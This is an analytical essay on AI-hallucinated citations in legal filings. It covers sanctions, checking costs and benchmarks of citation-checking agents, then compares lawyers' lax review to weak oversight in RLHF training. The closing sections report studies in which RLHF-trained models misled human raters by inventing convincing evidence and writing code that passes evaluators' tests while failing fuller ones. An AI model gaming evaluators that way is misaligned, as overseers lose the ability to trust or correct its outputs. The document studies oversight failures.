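Surveys show that lawyers value verification but don't measure how much of it they do. In a survey by the legal AI vendor Supio, *Why won't attorneys use AI output they can't verify?*, 99% of attorneys said they wouldn't use AI content they couldn't verify, and 79% wanted a human to review every output. Supio has an interest in the result, and the 99% figure measures an attitude rather than behavior, since a lawyer who refuses to use unverifiable content may still not open the links in content she could verify.

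*Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds*, published by Legal Cheek, reports a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal. In it, 67% said they had had to override or correct AI output, and 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. The 67% is more informative than a stated attitude because it describes something respondents did. It confirms that lawyers catch some errors but doesn't measure how many they miss, since a person who corrected one mistake and missed ten would give the same answer.

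Lawyers also have a reason to overstate their checking, since filing citations they haven't read is a breach of duty. Some may sincerely count a quick read as verification. Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, worked on CoCounsel's draft for six hours and could truthfully have told a survey that he reviewed it thoroughly. Records of which cited cases lawyers opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than survey answers, and the companies that run the databases are best placed to collect them.

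Lawyers are using AI despite distrust of it. AI use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Legal research was the most common use. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, a general chatbot whose citations they would have to look up elsewhere, and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel.

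### When the other side and the court do the checking

A lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations saves time, but her opponent, a law clerk and the judge may each have to look them up. At the 15 minutes per citation assumed above, three people each checking 30 citations would spend a total of 22.5 hours on work that the filer could have done in 7.5. A federal judge in Virginia, quoted in *Noland*, wrote that trying to find cases that don't exist causes an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

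Courts sometimes make the filer repay these costs. In *Lacey*, the $31,100 penalty went mostly toward the special master's fees and partly toward State Farm's legal costs. In *Noland*, the California Court of Appeal ordered the lawyer to pay the court $10,000 because the court had spent excessive time tracking down his authorities. The court called this sum conservative and based it on earlier penalties for frivolous appeals, not on a record of the hours lost.

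Noland's opponents received none of the $10,000. They had asked for all their legal fees, but the court refused because they had not reported the false citations, seemed to have learned of them only from the court, and had not documented their fees. They did recover their ordinary appeal costs. The ruling gives opponents some incentive to check citations, but only when they expect to find false ones. An opponent who spends a day confirming that every citation is genuine has no misconduct to report and no obvious claim to repayment.

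Clients can also suffer setbacks, as Lacey and Farris did. Yuvaraj gives an example from outside court, in which the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with mistakes that allegedly came from AI.

### Checking without a paid database

People without a lawyer have the same duty but fewer means to meet it. Florida's rule applies to them too, and possible sanctions include contempt and dismissal of the case. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial providers can bill up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues.

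The free archive CourtListener can confirm that many cases exist, but Liu and colleagues found that it lacks about one in ten. At that rate, about three real cases in a 30-citation brief would appear to be missing. The same brief would contain an average of 0.37 false citations at GPT-4o's best error rate, so a missing case would be far more likely to be real than invented, and a careful litigant could delete good authority.

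CourtListener also lacks official page numbers for some opinions and does not show whether a case is still good law, so a self-represented litigant may be unable to check pincites or validity. Checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for is harder still, because it requires legal knowledge that no database provides.

A free and nearly complete case database can make checking easier, but it doesn't ensure that people use it. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers every Canadian jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Ontario tribunal said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Yet Canada had the second-highest number of cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026.

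*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several AI models, which is a weak test if the models make the same mistakes. Some posted the advice for others to assess before acting on it. Most descriptions didn't mention checking. Some people may have checked without saying so, but the study suggests they often judged the advice by its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone.

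Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without improving access to case law, self-represented litigants may stop using AI. They could lose a useful source of help because they can't afford to check it.

### Whether sanctions deter

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) states that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. Its evidence is that courts have sanctioned lawyers and ordered them to certify their use of AI. That shows that penalties exist, but not that lawyers changed their behavior in response.

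Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that the number of filings with false citations kept growing despite well-publicized sanctions, and they quote an Indiana federal court that said "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But judges don't see the lawyers who started checking their citations because of earlier penalties. Recorded US cases involving lawyers rose about fivefold between October 2025 and October 2026. That seems too fast for wider AI use alone to explain, since use in Texas took two years to double. Better detection and heavier use by each lawyer could account for much of the rest. Sanctions haven't stopped false citations, but there might have been more without them.

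A rough calculation suggests that fines encourage some kinds of checking more than others. Looking up 30 citations takes an hour, which costs $300 if a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. If 31% of drafts contain a false citation and the fine is $10,000, as in *Noland*, the lookup pays for itself as long as courts fine at least one in ten of the lawyers who file a false citation ($300 ÷ ($10,000 × 0.31)).

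The remaining steps take another 6.5 hours and cost $1,950. No one has measured how often 30-citation drafts contain an error that only these steps would catch. Even if half the drafts did, the extra reading would pay for itself only if courts fined at least 39% of the lawyers who missed such an error ($1,950 ÷ ($10,000 × 0.5)). That seems unlikely, since courts rarely record a misrepresented case unless the same filing contains a more obvious error. A lawyer who cared only about fines would therefore have good reason to confirm that her cases exist but little reason to read them.

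Besides fining a lawyer, a judge can remove her from the case or report her to the bar, and a published order that names her may drive away clients. These risks give lawyers more reason to check, but only if they know that AI can invent authority. The lawyer in *Noland* said he didn't know, although the California State Bar had warned about false AI output almost two years earlier.

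## Software that checks citations

Software can look up every case in a brief in a minute or two, whereas a lawyer would need about an hour to look up 30 citations by hand. It is much less reliable at checking page numbers and judging whether a case supports the argument. It also flags many correct citations, which the lawyer then has to investigate.

### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT produces false citations and also tested how well AI systems detect them. Their 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors of all five kinds in half of them. The other 300, taken from the earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, are statements by AI models of what a particular case decided. The researchers checked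 these against Westlaw and found only 42 without an error. They set aside 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for testing.

The main system they tested is an agent, a language model that can use other software and choose its next action after seeing each result. It works as follows:

1. The agent lists each case citation in the excerpt, along with any quotation or statement of law attached to it.
2. It looks up the citation in CourtListener. If it finds nothing, it can try a keyword search there or a web search.
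3. If it finds the case, it opens the opinion, searches for the quoted words and reads selected lines.
4. After every action, it updates a written record that marks each item as correct, hallucinated or pending.
5. It stops when it has finished checking or has taken 30 actions, and returns the passages it judged to be false.

In one test, a brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision, and cited pages 608–09. The agent looked up page 608 and found nothing, so it tried page 599, where the case begins, and found both phrases in the opinion. But CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. The agent then searched the web but could not confirm the pages from an official source, so it left the page citation as pending.

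### How many errors the agents found

The table compares the agent running on GPT-5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running on its Opus 4.8 model. Recall is the share of errors that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
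| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, incorrect pincites | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, verbatim misquotes | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but most of its flags were false alarms. About three-quarters of Claude Code's flags were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors. It found so few wrong pincites that it may hardly have checked page numbers. Searching helped GPT-5, which found only 58.2% of the errors without tools.

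The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresentations, and only pincites were a serious weakness for it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found only 31% of the misquotations and 46% of the misrepresentations. Liu and colleagues write that all the models struggled most with pincites, misquotations and misrepresented content, which fairly describes the weaker models but not GPT-5.

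Some of these results may be better than a lawyer would get on a real brief. The researchers created non-existent citations by inventing reporters, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". False citations in practice often use a genuine reporter, which makes them harder to tell from real cases that the database lacks. Most of the misrepresentations (258 of 416) came from the 300 AI-written statements, so a system that flagged all 300 would have been right about 86% of them. The excerpts were also short. They had a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000, and GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 actions per excerpt.

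### Why errors got through

Based on the published rates, GPT-5 missed 49 of the 314 errors in the test set: 25 wrong pincites, 22 misrepresentations and two misquotations. Missing page numbers probably explain some of the missed pincite errors, since about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

The agent also missed errors because it used up its 30 actions, which accounted for 36.7% of GPT-5's misses. In 39.7% of the excerpts, GPT-5 wasted actions by repeating a citation lookup. Another 30.6% of its misses came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping before it had checked every citation or returning its answer in the wrong format. More actions and better engineering could reduce both problems.

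Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. CourtListener's lookup could not find 132 of the correct citations in the test set, many of which had only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the 132 as false, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code. The better agents looked elsewhere before deciding. For one case with only a Westlaw number, GPT-5 found a federal court document online that cited it, and accepted the citation. This method is riskier now that false citations appear in court documents too.

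However, missing cases explain only a small part of GPT-5's low precision. It flagged 33 of the 132 citations, but its precision implies about 385 false alarms in total.

Ovcharov, who tested models on Ukrainian statutes, estimated how complete a database has to be. With about 10 million of his 331 million citation records, every model's score was within five percentage points of its eventual level. Getting within two points took 54 million records. A partial collection works fairly well for statutes because many court decisions cite the same articles. It would probably work less well for American cases, because a database needs a separate entry for each one.

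### Models that had the right page to read

In an experiment reported in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), models accepted many wrong pincites even when they had the text of the cited page, so better access to opinions would not be enough to make pincite checks reliable. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, then altered some of them. He gave each model a passage with one citation marked, along with the cited page, or the whole document if the citation had no pincite. The model had to decide whether the source supported the passage and explain its answer.

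He tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When he replaced the case with an unrelated one, they caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he substituted another case cited in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

One passage quoted "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it accepted, its explanation described express support that was not on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt the citation.

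Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the models to check the specific page raised their recall but made them reject more correct citations. When GPT-5 checked citations to court opinions, this instruction raised its recall from 55.5% to 68.8% and the share of correct citations it rejected from 11.6% to 16.9%.

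Some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim, which would make the models' true recall slightly higher. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

An ordinary text search may check quotations better than a language model does. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A search for the exact words would have caught these errors, although it would also flag genuine quotations that a lawyer had shortened or adapted.

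### False alarms when errors are rare

Precision depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues contain one, which is probably far more than in most briefs. The same system would have lower precision on an ordinary brief because there would be fewer errors to find and more correct citations to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of citations with an error, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of correct citations that the system flags, then:

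precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The benchmark results imply that *f* is about 6% for Claude Code and 40% for GPT-5. The table applies these rates to 1,000 citations.

| | Claude Code | GPT-5 agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **246 errors (benchmark)** | | |
| Errors flagged | 154 | 208 |
| False alarms | 49 | 301 |
| Precision | 76% | 41% |
| **50 errors (5%)** | | |
| Errors flagged | 31 | 42 |
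| False alarms | 61 | 380 |
| Precision | 34% | 10% |

At a 5% error rate, about one in three of Claude Code's flags and one in ten of GPT-5's would be real errors. A court that screened all filings, including those written without AI, might see a lower error rate. At 1%, the share of flags that were real errors would fall to 9% for Claude Code and 2% for GPT-5.

These figures are approximate because the study scored passages of text rather than whole citations. A system could flag a citation and its quotation separately, which would count as two flags. The calculation also assumes that the mix of errors stays the same. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may raise fewer false alarms.

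GPT-5 rejected far fewer correct citations in Verma's experiment, 12% for court opinions and 14% for briefs. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the agent raised many of its false alarms because it had trouble finding the right text.

### Checkers that lawyers can use

Several companies now sell software that checks citations. *Fighting Hallucinations*, a column by Black in the ABA Journal, lists seven products but gives no accuracy tests. Some work inside Microsoft Word, while others check an uploaded document. CaseRead is free, and CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document. Black advises firms to compare the cost of AI tools for research, drafting and checking with the time those tools save, because traditional research may be cheaper.

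The products check different things. CiteSentinel confirms only that cases are valid, while BriefCatch's RealityCheck also looks for misquotations and misrepresented holdings. Clearbrief produces a report on every legal and factual citation in a document. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025), the report flags missing sources, formatting errors and "low semantic scores", which indicate that a source may not support the claim. Such a score may not reliably catch the errors that Verma's models missed, in which the source discussed the right subject but not the specific point.

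Clearbrief sells its report to partners who sign briefs that other people wrote (LawSites, *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report*, 2025). Such a report might have helped in *Lacey*, where each firm relied on the other to check the citations.

LawSites also published a test of CiteCheck AI, LawDroid's tool for comparing citations with CourtListener, in *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025). The journalist Bob Ambrogi uploaded the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, and the software identified all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. It also caught a couple of fake citations he had added to one of his own appeals briefs.

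CiteCheck AI also marked several of Ambrogi's real citations as invalid. Some had only a Westlaw number. In another, he had abbreviated "United States Department of Justice" to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", which the software treated as a different name. Ambrogi said he would rather have such warnings than not, but a lawyer who gets many false alarms may start to ignore them. His test covered only two documents. The software doesn't check statutes, regulations or articles.

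Clearbrief says it has solved the problem of Westlaw numbers by matching them to cases in its commercial databases, according to an article on Xira. Users of free tools still face this problem. Charlotin's PelAIkan checks three documents a month for free, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A limited search found no independent test of PelAIkan's accuracy.

CourtListener's citation lookup tool is also free. Its operator, the nonprofit Free Law Project, launched the tool with nearly ten million citations (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup API*, 2024), and it now covers more than 18 million. A user can submit about 50 pages of text at a time. The tool distinguishes between a reporter it doesn't recognize and a valid-looking citation it can't find (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*). A citation it can't find may refer to an invented case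 or to one that CourtListener doesn't have. The tool skips statutes, law journals and short references to an earlier citation.

Using the lookup tool directly takes some programming, but since May 2026 people have been able to search CourtListener from within Claude. *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) lists checking citations among the uses. This integration is similar to the Claude Code setup in the benchmark, which also searched CourtListener, so it will probably help people without a paid database spot invented cases but be poor at checking pincites.

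According to Vaquill AI's *Is CourtListener Reliable?*, CourtListener doesn't yet have a citator, but Free Law Project is developing one. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that Filevine, a legal software company, has introduced a citator that lets a lawyer highlight a passage and see whether later courts have undermined it. If the tool works as described, it could help with errors like the one in the Stanford audit, where Lexis+ AI cited a valid case for a passage about the overruled *Casey* decision.

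### Whether a checker misses the same errors

A database lookup can expose a case that the drafting model invented, even if the same model runs the search, because the result doesn't depend on how plausible the citation sounds. Yuvaraj's concern that automated checkers may share the flaws of the tools they check is therefore a weak objection to database lookups.

The objection is stronger when the checker has to judge whether a case supports a claim. All 14 configurations that Verma tested had trouble with wrong pages, so switching to another company's model would not remove the weakness. A second model could still help if it missed different citations. Two checkers that each miss 40% of wrong pages would both miss only 16% if their mistakes were independent, but the second would catch nothing new if it missed the same ones as the first. The average rates don't show how much the checkers'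 mistakes overlap.

A model can catch some of its own mistakes when it has the full source. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, had a small open model pick out particular kinds of clause from 120 contracts. They then used the same model in several roles to challenge, defend and recheck the results against the contract, which reduced the number of clauses it invented by 45%. They deliberately chose a model that did badly at first, so there was more to correct. Finding a clause in a contract is also easier than interpreting a court decision.

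### What is left for the lawyer

Software can do most of the work of confirming that cited cases exist and have the right names. Someone still has to resolve false alarms and look for important cases the draft leaves out. Whether they also have to read every cited case depends on how much risk they can accept.

The table shows the trade-off for a brief with 30 citations, assuming that 5% of citations contain an error, errors are independent, the agents perform as they did in the benchmark, a full check takes 15 minutes per citation, and the lawyer corrects every error in the citations she opens.

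| Citations the lawyer checks | Number | Time | Chance that an error remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Those that Claude Code flags | About 3 | 40 minutes | 43% |
| Those that the GPT-5 agent flags | About 13 | 3 hours | 21% |
| All | 30 | 7.5 hours | 0% |

Checking only the flagged citations saves several hours and removes many errors, but it leaves a substantial chance of filing a false or misused citation. In California it would also fall short of the standard in *Noland*, which applies to every citation.

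## What legal practice shows about weak oversight

Companies that build language models also rely on people to notice errors. They train their models partly on human ratings of answers, so an error that raters miss can affect how a model later behaves. The general problem is weak oversight, supervision by people who cannot, or in practice do not, reliably tell good output from bad. Lawyers' experience with AI is useful evidence about this problem, though the comparison has limits.

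### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

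RLHF makes a model more accurate only if raters approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. If they approve 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, training strongly rewards accuracy. But it doesn't reward accuracy at all if they approve 90% of both, and instead reinforces whatever else raters like, such as length or a confident tone.

Errors that raters consistently miss do more damage than errors they miss at random, which only weaken the training signal. If raters regularly approve false claims that come with a real citation, training can teach the model to attach real citations to false claims.

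The reward model can add its own mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models respond to superficial features of an answer and found that they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper attributed this partly to small imbalances in the training data, which training had magnified.

### Why law is a useful test

Errors in AI legal research get past lawyers even though lawyers are trained professionals, they can look up most sources in minutes, and courts can punish them for filing false citations. If review fails under conditions that look this favorable, it seems likely to fail at least as often when reviewers know less, have no sources to consult and face no penalty.

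That inference is reasonable but not certain, because law is a worse setting for oversight in some respects. A lawyer is trying to finish a brief, while a rater only has to judge the answer. A developer can also mix answers with known errors into raters' work and measure how many the raters catch, which courts cannot do with lawyers.

Lawyers already let errors through before AI added more for them to catch. Liu and colleagues found several citation errors when they ran their checking software on older briefs to state supreme courts, and they mention a made-up citation that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009.

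### Three ways a review can fail

A reviewer can miss an error for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Example from law | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer could not tell | A litigant without a full case database cannot confirm that a case is real | Expertise, better tools, access to sources |
| The reviewer could have told but did not look | Five lawyers signed the *Lexos* briefs without checking the citations | Time, incentives, a record of who checked what |
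| The reviewer checked the wrong property | A lawyer confirms that a case exists but not what the court held | A clear definition of what to check |

The legal evidence is strongest for reviewers who did not check the sources. In *Lacey*, *Lexos* and *Withers*, most reviewers never opened them, and those who did often found errors quickly. Liu and colleagues cite other cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time, including *Kaur v. Desso* in New York and *Dehghani v. Castro* in New Mexico.

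There is less evidence that lawyers are unable to detect the errors. The Stanford graders, who had time and written criteria, agreed on about 85% of answers, which suggests that experts can detect most of these errors with enough time and effort. This agreement isn't proof, because two graders can miss the same error. People without legal training or a good database are less likely to be able to detect the errors.

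Checking the wrong property of an answer is probably common, but it rarely appears in court records. In the appeal deadline example, the cited rule was real and on topic, so an evaluator who checked only those two points would have approved the wrong deadline.

Taranukhin and Shwartz, who devised that example, list eight kinds of failure, only one of which is a non-existent source. They expect existing tests to miss the most errors when a real source does not support the claim, has less authority than the answer suggests, or applies at a different stage of a case. They have not yet tested this expectation on the output of real tools.

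In *Farris*, Howe reviewed CoCounsel's draft but did not adequately check it against the sources. A more experienced lawyer who reviewed it the same way might have missed the same errors.

### An experiment on misleading raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two tasks, neither of them legal:

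- **Reading.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage.
- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run their own tests.

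The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared answers from before and after RLHF. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the evaluators' habit of writing a few easy tests.

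| | Reading, specialized reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers. The evaluators spent at least as long checking after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and slightly more time on the programs written after RLHF.

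After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluator ran a real check that missed the problem, like a lawyer who checks only that a case exists.

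The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a passage. The reading results therefore describe people who had the source but not enough time to finish checking it.

### What later work found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll has since seriously challenged the experiment. They examined its code and found that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the passage, these models could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The model in training received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer.

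Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, gave both models the full passage and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

When the researchers kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the earlier fall. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they did not rerun that experiment.

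Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the information to reflect realistic human evaluation. They did not mention this in the original paper. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF, and their criticism is persuasive for the reading task.

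Because the reward model never had the passage, the flawed experiment is a closer match for legal cases in which a lawyer reads an AI answer without opening the cited case. Training against that reward model favored persuasive arguments, and accuracy improved greatly once the full text was available. The parallel is loose because a reward model is software, but it suggests that expertise is of limited help to a reviewer who doesn't read the source.

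A separate experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On one of the benchmarks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). A real citation can mislead in much the same way when it does not support the claim it is attached to.

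### Whether citations win approval

If raters reward citations without opening them, RLHF could encourage models to add citations that don't support their claims. The largest study of this, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers general web searches. It collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI models that search the web. They tended to prefer answers with more citations.

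The researchers then had a language model check about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, where a higher number means a stronger association with winning a vote. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.273. These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes. But the gap would probably be larger if users had often opened the cited pages.

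Researchers judging scientific answers were more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar advantage in the variety of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

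In a second, much smaller dataset, raters who had or were pursuing PhDs penalized answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty does not show that the raters checked what the sources said.

Developers often use language models instead of human raters to judge answers. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same scientific answers that researchers judged, without giving the models access to the sources. All four favored varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same advantage in variety made an answer 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. Replacing human raters with models may therefore increase the reward for citations that look good.

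Evidence about legal answers is more limited. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people without legal training were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. They may have mistaken complex language for quality. The law professors also preferred AI answers to their peers', but neither result isolates the effect of confidence or citations. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research, not specific to law, that found people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

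### Objections to the comparison

Practicing lawyers use AI tools rather than rate answers to train them, so the court cases show what happens when someone relies on a finished product. None of the cases shows that a legal tool learned to mislead from lawyers' approval. The two roles can overlap, because developers sometimes train on users' votes, as in the Chatbot Arena data that Wen's team used. If a vendor trained on lawyers' ratings, a favorable rating from a lawyer who had not opened the cited case would reward the answer whether or not it was right. This is a risk, but it has not been documented as a cause of the errors in legal tools.

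Hallucination also has causes unrelated to raters. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that it can arise during initial training, during later training or while the model is answering. In legal tools, failed searches are another cause, and they contributed to almost half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations in the Stanford audit.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that models will make errors after initial training even if every statement in the training data is true. Their proof treats a model as a classifier that has to separate valid statements from plausible false ones:

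error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small at this stage. The ratio is also small when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for any birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Obscure court decisions may pose a similar problem, though the paper does not test this.

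Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training does not remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Searching a database helps, but the same scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails.

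"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, not answering earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. But this assumes that the grader recognizes every wrong answer. If the grader catches only a share *d* of them and marks the rest as correct, the threshold falls to 1 − (1 − *t*)/*d*. A grader who catches half lowers it from 90% to 80%. One who catches a tenth lowers it to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than not answering.

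RLHF can reduce hallucinations too, and Kalai and colleagues give conspiracy theories and common misconceptions as examples. Raters can often recognize these without looking anything up, but a misstated holding from an unfamiliar case is much harder to recognize that way.

Court cases also overrepresent failure, so they cannot show how often expert review fails. That rate matters more for training a model than for a court filing. Citing one invented case can get a lawyer sanctioned, but a few missed errors among thousands of ratings may have little effect on a model unless they follow a pattern.

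Finally, lawyers and paid raters have different incentives. A lawyer risks a fine and her reputation, while a rater may lose only a bonus. In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. At the 40.8% error rate in the table, an evaluator who spent three minutes on each judgment would earn about $48 an hour. If evaluators had been free to spend 15 minutes on each passage and had judged every answer correctly, they would have earned $12 an hour. When pay is per item, careful checking can earn less per hour than quick checking, even with a bonus for accuracy.

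Developers can change raters' working conditions more easily than courts can change a law firm's workload. They can pay raters by the hour, give them enough time to read the source, and record whether they opened it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and recommends separate ratings for specific qualities and a "cannot judge" option. These measures might lead paid raters to check sources more reliably than busy lawyers do.

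These objections rule out the strong claim that lawyers' mistakes show RLHF must produce misleading models. The mistakes still support a narrower conclusion, that people may not check a claim even when they can. The lawyers in *Lexos* could have looked up every citation, and their professional duties required them to. A developer who gives raters a link to the source still needs to find out whether they open it and compare it with the claim.
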